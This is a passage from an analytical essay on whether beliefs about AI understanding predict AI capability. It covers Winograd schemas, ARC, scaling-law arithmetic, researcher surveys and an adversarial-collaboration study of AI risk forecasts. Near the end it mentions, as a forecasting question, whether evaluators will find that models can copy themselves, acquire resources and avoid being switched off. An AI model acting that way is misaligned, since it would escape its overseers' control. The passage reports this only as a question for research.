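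The history of Winograd schemas, which Mitchell recounts in the Quanta essay, fits the sceptics' view less well. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word, such as "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and the same sentence ending in "empty". The reader has to say what "it" refers to. In 2016 the best program in a competition got 58 per cent right, where guessing gives 50. Language models soon did much better, but researchers suspected that the models were using shortcuts. In 2019 they built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences, after removing those that a simple AI method could easily solve. Models that had matched people on the original schemas scored much lower on the new set, as the sceptics would expect. By 2021 larger models were getting about 97 per cent on one of the older sets and nearly 90 per cent on WinoGrande, where people got 94.

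Mitchell still doubted that the models understood, partly because of results under a stricter scoring method. The two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, so a system that ignores the changed word gets one of them right. It scores 50 per cent when sentences are scored singly and zero when it must get both right. A follow-up study that required both answers found the models much less accurate than people. The sceptics had twice correctly identified a problem with the scores. But larger models' scores recovered after the first problem was corrected, which someone who believed in a ceiling on this kind of test would not have expected.

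Mitchell and Krakauer think large statistical models will do best on problems with enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people will do best on problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. This forecast would look wrong if AI systems began to outdo experts in new fields where hardly anyone had written anything.

### Learning a skill quickly

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) moves attention from what a system can do to how it came to be able to do it. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, each task contributes

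difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

All of these are amounts of information. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, the difficulty is 100 units for both, and both began with 50 units of relevant knowledge. The first needed 50 units of experience and the second needed 9,950. The first scores 100 / (50 + 50) = 1 and the second scores 100 / (50 + 9,950) = 0.01, even though they play equally well.

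Chollet therefore thinks high scores can be a poor sign of what a system will do next. Developers can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough practice or by building in the answers, as chess programmers did. He predicted no ceiling on skills produced this way, but he predicted that systems would fail when a task is new and there are only a few examples to learn from. To test this, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw on basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, that is close to what Mitchell wanted to test.

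Chollet's account is closest to functional understanding, though it concerns how fast a system gains that understanding in a new subject. He also states more clearly than the others what would count against his account. A system that learned new tasks from as few examples as people need, without special preparation, would be intelligent by his definition, whatever it was made of. A high score on ARC alone wouldn't show this, because a company might have generated millions of similar puzzles for practice, and that practice belongs in the denominator of the fraction. Companies seldom publish what they train on, so outsiders often can't calculate the fraction.

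Chollet changed his assessment when o3 did well on ARC in December 2024. He credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked, but denied that it was a general intelligence. In her 2025 debate with Bubeck, Bender objected that a benchmark is always a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it, according to the Computer History Museum.

### One author, several claims

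The same author can make more than one kind of claim, as Bender and Koller do when they discuss translation. They wrote that if translation systems trained only on separate texts in each language came to match systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their thesis. That gives the thesis a specific test. They then suggested another conclusion, that accurate translation doesn't require a system to understand either language. On that reading, their claim about meaning would survive success at translation, but it would no longer support a forecast about translation.

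They also considered whether O could keep up the deception indefinitely if it had enough text. They answered that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies, though memorising might still earn high scores in tests "where perfection is not expected". This predicts only that some errors will persist, which is a weaker claim than saying that O will fail whenever a conversation depends on the real world. It also assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but a system can instead compress what it reads, as the small multiplication rules showed.

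Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* reconstructs a similar shift in Marcus's case. In the reconstruction, Marcus argues that GPT makes mistakes no person would make, so it lacks a world model and will stay deficient until somebody adds one. He then argues that even if enough data let GPT answer every reasoning problem, it would only be using something like a giant lookup table, and nobody should be impressed. The argument first predicts a limit on what GPT can do, then dismisses its success if it passes that limit. (The essay replies that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.) Mitchell and Krakauer make the same shift more openly. They say that large models might find correlations good enough for near-perfect scores on any test without humanlike understanding, and ask whether "shortcut" would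 still be the right word.

A person can honestly believe that a system's words lack meaning and also expect it to fail, but readers often treat the first belief as support for the second. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that Bender and Koller's thesis is convincing on some common definitions of "meaning" but not on others, and criticizes papers that cite it in support of much stronger claims. One of those papers cited the thesis to motivate a new training technique, even though the model still learned only from form.

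Bender's emphasis has shifted. In 2020 she and Koller recommended testing models across many tasks, reasoning that a system that captured meaning should do well on all of them. They called SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, a good step. By 2026 language models had matched or beaten people on many of its tasks, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) Bender says people wrongly took SuperGLUE's claimed variety for a sign of generality. At the 2025 debate she held that sensible output shows only how closely a system models its training data. If so, no output could be evidence of understanding. Her slides for *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026) summarise the octopus's achievement as "patterns in form", which describes what it learns without specifying what it can do.

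This makes her central thesis a claim about meaning. The mathematics blogger Scott Aaronson titled a post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mocking anyone who thought that a parrot couldn't do mathematics. Someone who only meant by "parrot" that the system's words refer to nothing can accept the proof and still use the label.

Bender does offer advice that bears on capability. She told TIME that to expect a system to learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic", and in her slides she advises people to ask whether a system's input contains enough information to produce an accurate output. If a photograph of a face carries no information about whether the person is a criminal, no program can extract any, whether or not it understands. Where someone can show that the information is missing, this is the best available argument for a limit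 on capability. That is much harder to show for language models trained on a large share of everything people have written.

Marcus has changed his position too, though less than his tone might suggest. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", and The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) summed up his view as that generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. After the Riemann proof, Marcus said instead that the limit was Claude's dependence on Alpöge. He could fairly say he had asked for this all along, since he had long hoped to combine scientists' causal reasoning with the power of computers. But his claim is now about how much human guidance the systems need, and it would be wrong if a system produced a comparable result without any.

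| Author | Sense of understanding | Predicted failure | What would count against it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Semantic | Text-only systems fail when a task requires linking words to new situations | A text-only system that handles such tasks as well as people do | Ceiling, at times persistent errors or meaning |
| Bender, 2025–26 | Semantic | None that follows from the point about meaning | No output would | Meaning |
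| Browning and LeCun | Semantic and functional | Text-only systems never approach human intelligence | A text-only system that matches people, including on physical problems | Ceiling |
| Marcus | Functional | Absurd mistakes and lost threads until someone adds explicit world models | Reliable work on unfamiliar problems by a language model without such additions | Ceiling and persistent errors |
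| Mitchell and Krakauer | Functional | Scores fall when testers remove shortcuts | Scores that hold up however testers vary the problems | Persistent errors, at times meaning |
| Chollet | Nearest to functional | Poor results on new tasks with few examples | Learning new tasks as efficiently as people do | Ceiling on learning from few examples |

### Predicting the kind of error without the date

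Hardly any of these accounts includes a number. Bender and Koller write that O's use of language will "eventually" diverge from that of someone who understands. Marcus's diminishing returns could mean that progress halves each year or that it stops. Mitchell and Krakauer don't say how far or how often a score must fall before it indicates a missing concept. Someone could agree with all of them and be no closer to estimating whether a model will be able to do an accountant's job in 2028.

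A sceptic can reply that good theories often work like this. An engineer who sees that a bridge has no expansion joints can predict that it will crack in hot weather, near the supports, even if she has no idea in which summer. Her forecast is still useful, and it could be proved wrong, because the cracks might appear in winter or in the middle of the span.

A sceptic's predictions of failure can test for understanding if they are as specific as an engineer's. Suppose a sceptic predicts only that a model will eventually make a foolish mistake. If the model's error rate is one in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one error in 10,000 answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99 per cent. This is true whether or not the model understands the subject, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the mistake is not evidence either way. Suppose instead that the sceptic predicts that the model's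 score will fall by at least 20 points when testers reword the problems without making them harder. If the probability of such a fall is 0.7 for a system without functional understanding and 0.1 for a system with it, seeing the fall multiplies the odds against understanding by 7. The sceptic has to specify the size of the fall, but not the date.

Even a correct forecast of this kind holds only for a limited time. WinoGrande showed, with a harder test, that shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores. But anyone who used the lower scores to predict what language models could do two years later would have been badly wrong. To forecast capability at a particular date, a sceptic also needs to estimate how quickly larger or better-trained models close such gaps, and the claim that today's models lack understanding doesn't provide that estimate.

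## The view that scale supplies whatever capability needs

Scaling proponents use the scaling laws to estimate how quickly models improve as they get larger. Some think that scale produces understanding, which makes the systems capable. Others think a forecaster can ignore understanding and extend the trend lines.

### The murderer's name

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks scale produces understanding. In an interview for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he accepted that chatbots only predict the next word, but argued that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". He had given GPT-4 a riddle in which the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint would fade to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the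 blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. The answer also included a warning that hadn't occurred to Hinton: if he painted the yellow rooms white, the colour might be off once the yellow faded.

Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a fuller version of the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In his example, a model has to predict the word after "the murderer's name is" on the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot. A system that has learned only which words tend to follow "name is" will spread its guesses over all the common names, while one that has kept track of the characters can narrow them down to perhaps ten. To do much better than one in ten, it has to work out who had the key and who lied about the train. Sutskever concluded that as a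 model's predictions improve, so does its understanding of the text.

He meant something close to functional understanding. On his account, a network that predicts text very well has learned "some representation of the process that produced the text", and that process includes people, their motives and the situations they are in. (Hinton also told CBS that AI systems have experiences in the same sense as people do, but the argument about prediction doesn't depend on that.)

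Sutskever also answered critics who think text leaves out too much. Networks trained only on text, without any images, still represent red as closer to orange than to blue. He thought that facts about the visible world gradually get into text, so a learner with enough text can pick them up. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs sight, while a model can train on trillions. He called the relation between text and images "more of an exchange rate" than a boundary. If he is right, a model can learn the things that LeCun and Mitchell thought nobody writes down, but it needs a great deal of text to do so.

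The weak point in the argument is the claim that good prediction requires understanding. A model could name the culprit correctly more than one time in ten by always choosing the character who seems least suspicious, without following the alibis. If the novel is famous, the model's training data may include a review that reveals the ending. The argument is convincing when the novel is new and the accuracy is higher than such shortcuts could reach, but we can't use it to judge how close a particular model has come to that accuracy.

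*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) raises a different objection. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote the essay as a debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The Believer says that the shortest way to store a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The Skeptic replies that Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and that being given the theory doesn't make someone cleverer. Training that compresses the world's text might similarly leave a model with a great deal of understanding but little ability to gain more. This is Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one, and it matters most for forecasts about new fields.

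Sutskever sometimes made a stronger claim that is less useful for forecasting. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), he described prediction as "the way you operationalize understanding". Taken literally, this equates understanding with success, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition nearly does, so the concept of understanding can't help anyone predict success.

### Winning without understanding the game

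People who think trend lines are enough to forecast AI capability usually cite Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research. Many chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. Some of the losing researchers objected, correctly, that people don't play chess this way, but the program had won anyway.

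Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from people who use more computing power for search and learning. He concluded that designers should stop trying to build in simple ways of thinking about space or objects, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. Mitchell suggests nearly the opposite, that designers begin with what babies know.

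*The Bitter Lesson* gives no timeline for progress. Sutton notes that the pattern took a further 20 years to repeat in Go, and someone who had accepted his lesson in 1997 could not have predicted that delay from it. He also cared how machines think, since he wanted systems that "can discover like we can".

Forecasters get their dates by extending trends. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points to an index that combines more than 40 benchmarks and asks readers to imagine the future its rising lines imply. Patel's Believer likewise ends the debate by telling the Skeptic to stop theorising about the nature of intelligence and look at the trend line. The Believer argues that nobody needs a theory of why scaling works, because engineers built steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

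But the same Believer had already argued that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution. Both arguments support the same forecast. Patel himself gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040, and readers can't tell from that figure which argument persuaded him.

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark were 40, 55 and 70 per cent in three successive years. Nora thinks the models understand the subject better each year, and forecasts 85 per cent for the next. Tom thinks they understand nothing, but he extends the trend and makes the same forecast. Their forecasts can differ for a new benchmark in an unfamiliar field, where there is no trend to extend. Nora has a reason to expect that understanding of neighbouring fields will carry over, while Tom has to wait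 for the first few scores before he can forecast.

### Working the scaling formula

The best-measured trend lines are the scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as a power law in model size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. This means that each tenfold increase in one of these reduces the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one.

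Early scaling researchers advised developers with a fixed budget to train very large models on relatively little text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. That meant about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier advice to extrapolation from the first stages of training runs. It adds that the 20-to-one ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more tokens per parameter, as Meta did with its small Llama 3.

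To calculate the loss, a program looks at the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes minus the natural logarithm of it, and averages the results. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since writers could often have chosen a different word. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

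1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs about 100 times as much computation. That extra computation raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from about 14 per cent (e^−1.94) to about 16 per cent (e^−1.81).

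The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. The new version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

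| | Loss at Chinchilla's size | Loss with ten times both | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The two versions nearly agree about Chinchilla but disagree about the limit. Under the original constants, a large enough model could reach a loss of 1.75, but under the re-fit no model of any size could. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described its own data well, but that its predictions for larger models got worse the further their computing power exceeded that of the models used for fitting. This is a serious drawback for forecasting, which is mostly about models larger than any that exist.

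### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not predict capability, because no task appears in the formula. Suppose Sutskever's detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and the murderer's name is a single token. If a model raises the probability it gives the right name from 0.1 to 0.9, it has gone from guessing to solving the case. Its loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. Averaged over the whole novel, the improvement is about 0.00002, which is too small to show in the rounded figures above. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in whether they can solve murders.

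Chinchilla used the same computing power as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text, and the formula puts its loss about 0.05 lower. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The lower loss was a good guide to the average, but nobody could have used the formula to predict which four subjects would get worse.

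In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a manuscript on the PhilSci-Archive, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that often share a name. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law in computing power. The exponents they cite run from −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times the computing power should cut the error by 15 to 55 per cent. They call this hypothesis falsifiable, since experiments could show that the error stops falling, but uninteresting, because people care about the error only if something else improves with it.

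The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as a model's error falls. This is the claim that investors and worried governments have reason to care about, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute it, because its proponents don't say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model still can't do something, they can answer that an even larger one will. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this "an empty check that yields no empirical cash" and ask proponents to name exact abilities in advance.

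People usually demand exact forecasts from sceptics, but a scaling proponent who says that models will eventually learn to plan a building project is no more exact than Bender and Koller are about the octopus.

Part of the unpredictability may come from how researchers measure performance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent leaps in arithmetic disappeared under a different measure. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Researchers who scored only whole answers would report that arithmetic had suddenly emerged, when they could have predicted the improvement by tracking accuracy per digit.

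A proponent can also object that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made unpredictability part of the strong hypothesis and then complained that it predicts nothing, when proponents do make specific forecasts. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview published by Patel in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive gave a 90 per cent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expected AI to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years. The software forecast, at least, can be checked if people agree on what counts as end to end. But neither forecast follows from a scaling law, and if the software one fails, Amodei could keep his belief in scaling and say that only the timing was wrong. To make the belief itself testable, a proponent has to say beforehand how late a forecast can be before they would give up the belief.

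### The recipe changes

The scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers could foresee a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Huang mentioned to Sutskever an estimate that the world has between 4 and 20 trillion useful tokens, though he wasn't sure it was right. The Skeptic in Patel's essay opens with this shortage, an argument that doesn't depend on whether models understand what they read.

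Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, a growing share of the gains has come from other methods. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, perhaps in thousands of steps, and a program or a person grades the result. Training then makes the steps that led to good results more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can use more computing power on harder questions. Developers also give them tools, such as a way to run code or, for the Riemann proof, a program that checks each step.

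Patel's Believer described in 2023 how this might work. Once a model solves a kind of problem one time in 100, developers can reward the successes until it succeeds ten times in 100, then 90, and then move on to longer problems. The Skeptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities rather than bring out those it already had. Models trained this way have since progressed from contest problems to research mathematics, so the Skeptic's objection no longer looks strong for tasks that a program can grade.

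### Does it still count as scaling?

Amodei thinks these gains are of the same kind as earlier ones. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, including computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and a training goal that can be used at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards. He said that scores on contest mathematics, and on many other tasks, rise with the logarithm of the length of reinforcement learning. If ten times the training takes a model from 50 per cent to 60, each further ten points will take another tenfold increase, so going from 50 to 80 will take 1,000 times the original training.

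Amodei's 2017 document already covered reinforcement learning in games, so he isn't changing his story after the fact. Sutton also named search and learning in 2019, and gave self-play as an example of learning. But Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas don't apply to reinforcement learning, and Patel pointed out to Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for it. Someone who trusts the newer trend in reinforcement learning as much as the older one is relying largely on what companies report about their own models.

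Sutskever no longer talks about scale as he did in 2023. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Patel published in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He didn't believe 100 times more scale would transform everything. He said "I wouldn't even call it scaling" about the money and computing power going into reinforcement learning, because the real question was whether anyone could use them more productively.

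Sutskever's reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and he and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. He suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would explain why models did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

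Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in seeing and moving, but not in mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He thought that people must be better at learning than models are, and that researchers could find out how and build the same ability into machines. He had therefore come to agree with the sceptics that models lack some functional understanding, though he had been the best-known defender of the claim that prediction produces it. He did not accept their forecast of a lasting ceiling on capability.

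The gains since 2024 give some support to sceptics who said that predicting more text would not be enough, because developers did add something else. That doesn't prove that text prediction had reached its limit, and Amodei said that pre-training was still producing gains. The changes give less support to Marcus's demand for explicit world models, because reinforcement learning is the kind of method Sutton recommended, a general one that improves with computing power. The tools are harder to classify. People wrote the rules of Lean and much of its library by hand, so a sceptic can count Lean as built-in human knowledge. A proponent of scale can reply that the chess program that beat Kasparov also had the rules of chess built in.

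Much of this dispute is about the word "scale", so Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word helps. One question that remains is whether companies could have produced today's systems by only repeating the 2023 recipe with 100 times the computing power. That question has an answer, but nobody is likely to spend the money to find out. Another is whether reinforcement learning on some tasks improves performance on tasks left out of training. This second question directly affects forecasts, and people can test it.

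In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that companies' spending on reinforcement learning suggested that a system that learns like a person was not close. If it were, they would have no reason to pay suppliers to build practice tasks for using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. When he put a similar objection to Amodei, and suggested that Sutton might share it, Amodei replied that nobody intends to teach every skill separately. He said that the first GPT model, trained on a narrow range of literary text, did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 generalised because it learned from a broad sample of the web. He expected the same from reinforcement learning as companies broadened it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He had some doubt only about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

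A developer could test these expectations by training three models on everything except spreadsheet work, using one, ten and 100 times the computing power, and giving each model the same new spreadsheet tasks. Amodei should expect the spreadsheet scores to rise along with scores on other work. If the spreadsheet scores stay flat, AI systems could still become much more capable, but only as fast as companies can build practice tasks for each new kind of work.

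## Whether people who disagree about understanding forecast differently

By November 2025, Sutskever thought that models generalise much worse than people and that more scale alone would not transform everything. One person's opinions can't show whether such beliefs usually go together. Finding out requires surveying many people about both understanding and the future, then comparing their answers.

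The most direct data come from the NLP Community Metasurvey of May to June 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds programs to handle human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) received 480 completed surveys. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, they reported results for the 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who had done so.

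Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The figure rose to 67 per cent if the model could also learn from images or sensors. Respondents were judging what such models could become, not whether the models of 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should.

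They then used rank correlation to measure how answers to different questions were related. This method ranks respondents by how strongly they agree with each of two statements and measures how closely the two rankings match, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (identical). In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, though respondents again chose their own definition.

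| Statement | Share who agreed | Correlation with "a text-only model could understand" |
|---|---|---|
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | +0.42 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | +0.30 |
| Solving some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | −0.38 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | −0.35 |

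If half of respondents said yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that 71 per cent of those who said yes to the first also said yes to the second, compared with 29 per cent of those who said no to the first. For a correlation of 0.30, the figures would be 65 and 35 per cent. Someone who knew a researcher's view of understanding could guess their view of AGI better than chance, but would often be wrong.

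In the table, 51 per cent of respondents thought a text-only model could understand and only 17 per cent thought scaling would solve practically everything, so at least about a third held the first view without the second. Michael and colleagues describe "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM means language model), but they warn that none of the correlations is extremely strong and that individuals don't divide cleanly into the two camps. They also suggest treating the answers as something between beliefs and signals. A respondent may recognise a statement as a camp's slogan and answer according to whether they belong to that camp.

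The statement about understanding also includes the condition "given enough data and computational resources", which makes it partly a claim about what scale can achieve. Anyone impressed by scale therefore has a reason to agree with both this statement and the one about scaling, whatever they think understanding is. Neither the AGI statement nor the scaling statement gives a date by which it could be checked, and the scaling statement allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century.

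### Surveys since ChatGPT

The closest later survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), ran from November 2024 to January 2025. It collected complete responses from 303 researchers in fields ranging from machine learning to neuroscience. Only 36 per cent said that current language models lack language understanding. Højer and colleagues regard this as a change from the even split of 2022. About 30 per cent agreed that current systems are intelligent, and 40 per cent thought that future systems based on similar technology would be.

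The shift towards crediting models with understanding may be smaller than it looks. In 2022 people had to agree or disagree with a statement, but in the later survey they ticked the abilities they thought were missing. An unticked box can mean that someone wasn't sure. The list also included embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, and 47 per cent didn't tick it, although ChatGPT has no body.

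Højer and colleagues asked about understanding and about future systems, but they don't report whether the two sets of answers were correlated. They published the responses, so someone else could check. Even then, the belief that future systems will be intelligent is a weak substitute for a forecast of what they will do.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in a larger survey, of 475 people, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. We can't tell from that figure whether the doubters were the same people who deny that models understand. Some of them may have expected companies to run out of money or data.

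### How to look for a crux

Surveys of what people believe seldom include questions about what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would move them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail. Participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers didn't choose them for their views on machine understanding, so the project's method is useful here, but its results aren't direct evidence about understanding.

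Of the 22 participants, eleven were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical of the risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position before proposing cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly eleven of the best into precise questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, then about an hour on each forecast in a further round for the most promising ones.

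For every candidate crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux didn't happen. They then used two measures. The "value of information" is how much one person expects to change their forecast on learning the answer. In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and gives a 35 per cent chance that AI will show a certain dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 15.7. Her figures are consistent, because

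0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

The "value of discrimination" is how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. In another example, Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40. Both would say 90 per cent if AI caused an enormous acceleration in economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it didn't. But Alice gives that acceleration a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44. They already agree about what it would mean, so once they know whether it has happened they will hardly disagree at all. (The organisers calculated both measures on a logarithmic scale, because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18.)

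The same method would work for understanding. Suppose Nora gives a 50 per cent chance that an AI system will keep a small company's accounts unaided in 2028, and Tom gives 15 per cent. Next year someone will test whether such systems notice when an assumption changes. Nora thinks a pass is 80 per cent likely, and Tom thinks 10 per cent. If both would forecast 60 per cent after a pass and 10 per cent after a failure, either result will close the 35-point gap between them. If Nora would stay at 50 and Tom at 15 whatever the result, the test is not a crux for this forecast.

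### How little the two sides moved

The risk sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to their opponents' arguments. Lack of effort doesn't explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since the median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could also summarise the other side's case well.

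The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates in its summary that the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. Even after a positive finding, the median risk sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent.

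This lack of movement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, in which about 34 per cent reported changing their beliefs.

Another 24 per cent said they had not, and the rest, about 41 per cent, said it was complicated. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, the journal version of the institute's study, appeared in 2025.

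Concerned participants and risk sceptics disagreed little on some questions about capability. The median concerned participant gave a 65 per cent chance of a milestone in AI coding by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 70. The sceptics also had the higher median for AI solving new mathematical problems, at 20 per cent against 10. The concerned group's medians were several times higher for robotics (20 per cent against 5) and for AI writing AI (10 against 2). The question of whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year until 2030 had no value as a crux for the median person in either group.

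The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Risk sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, and concerned participants would become less worried if certain alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new evidence. Participants could also be deferring to their own circle, which would lead people in the same circle to share sets of beliefs even where no argument connects those beliefs.

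### Agreement about the next few years

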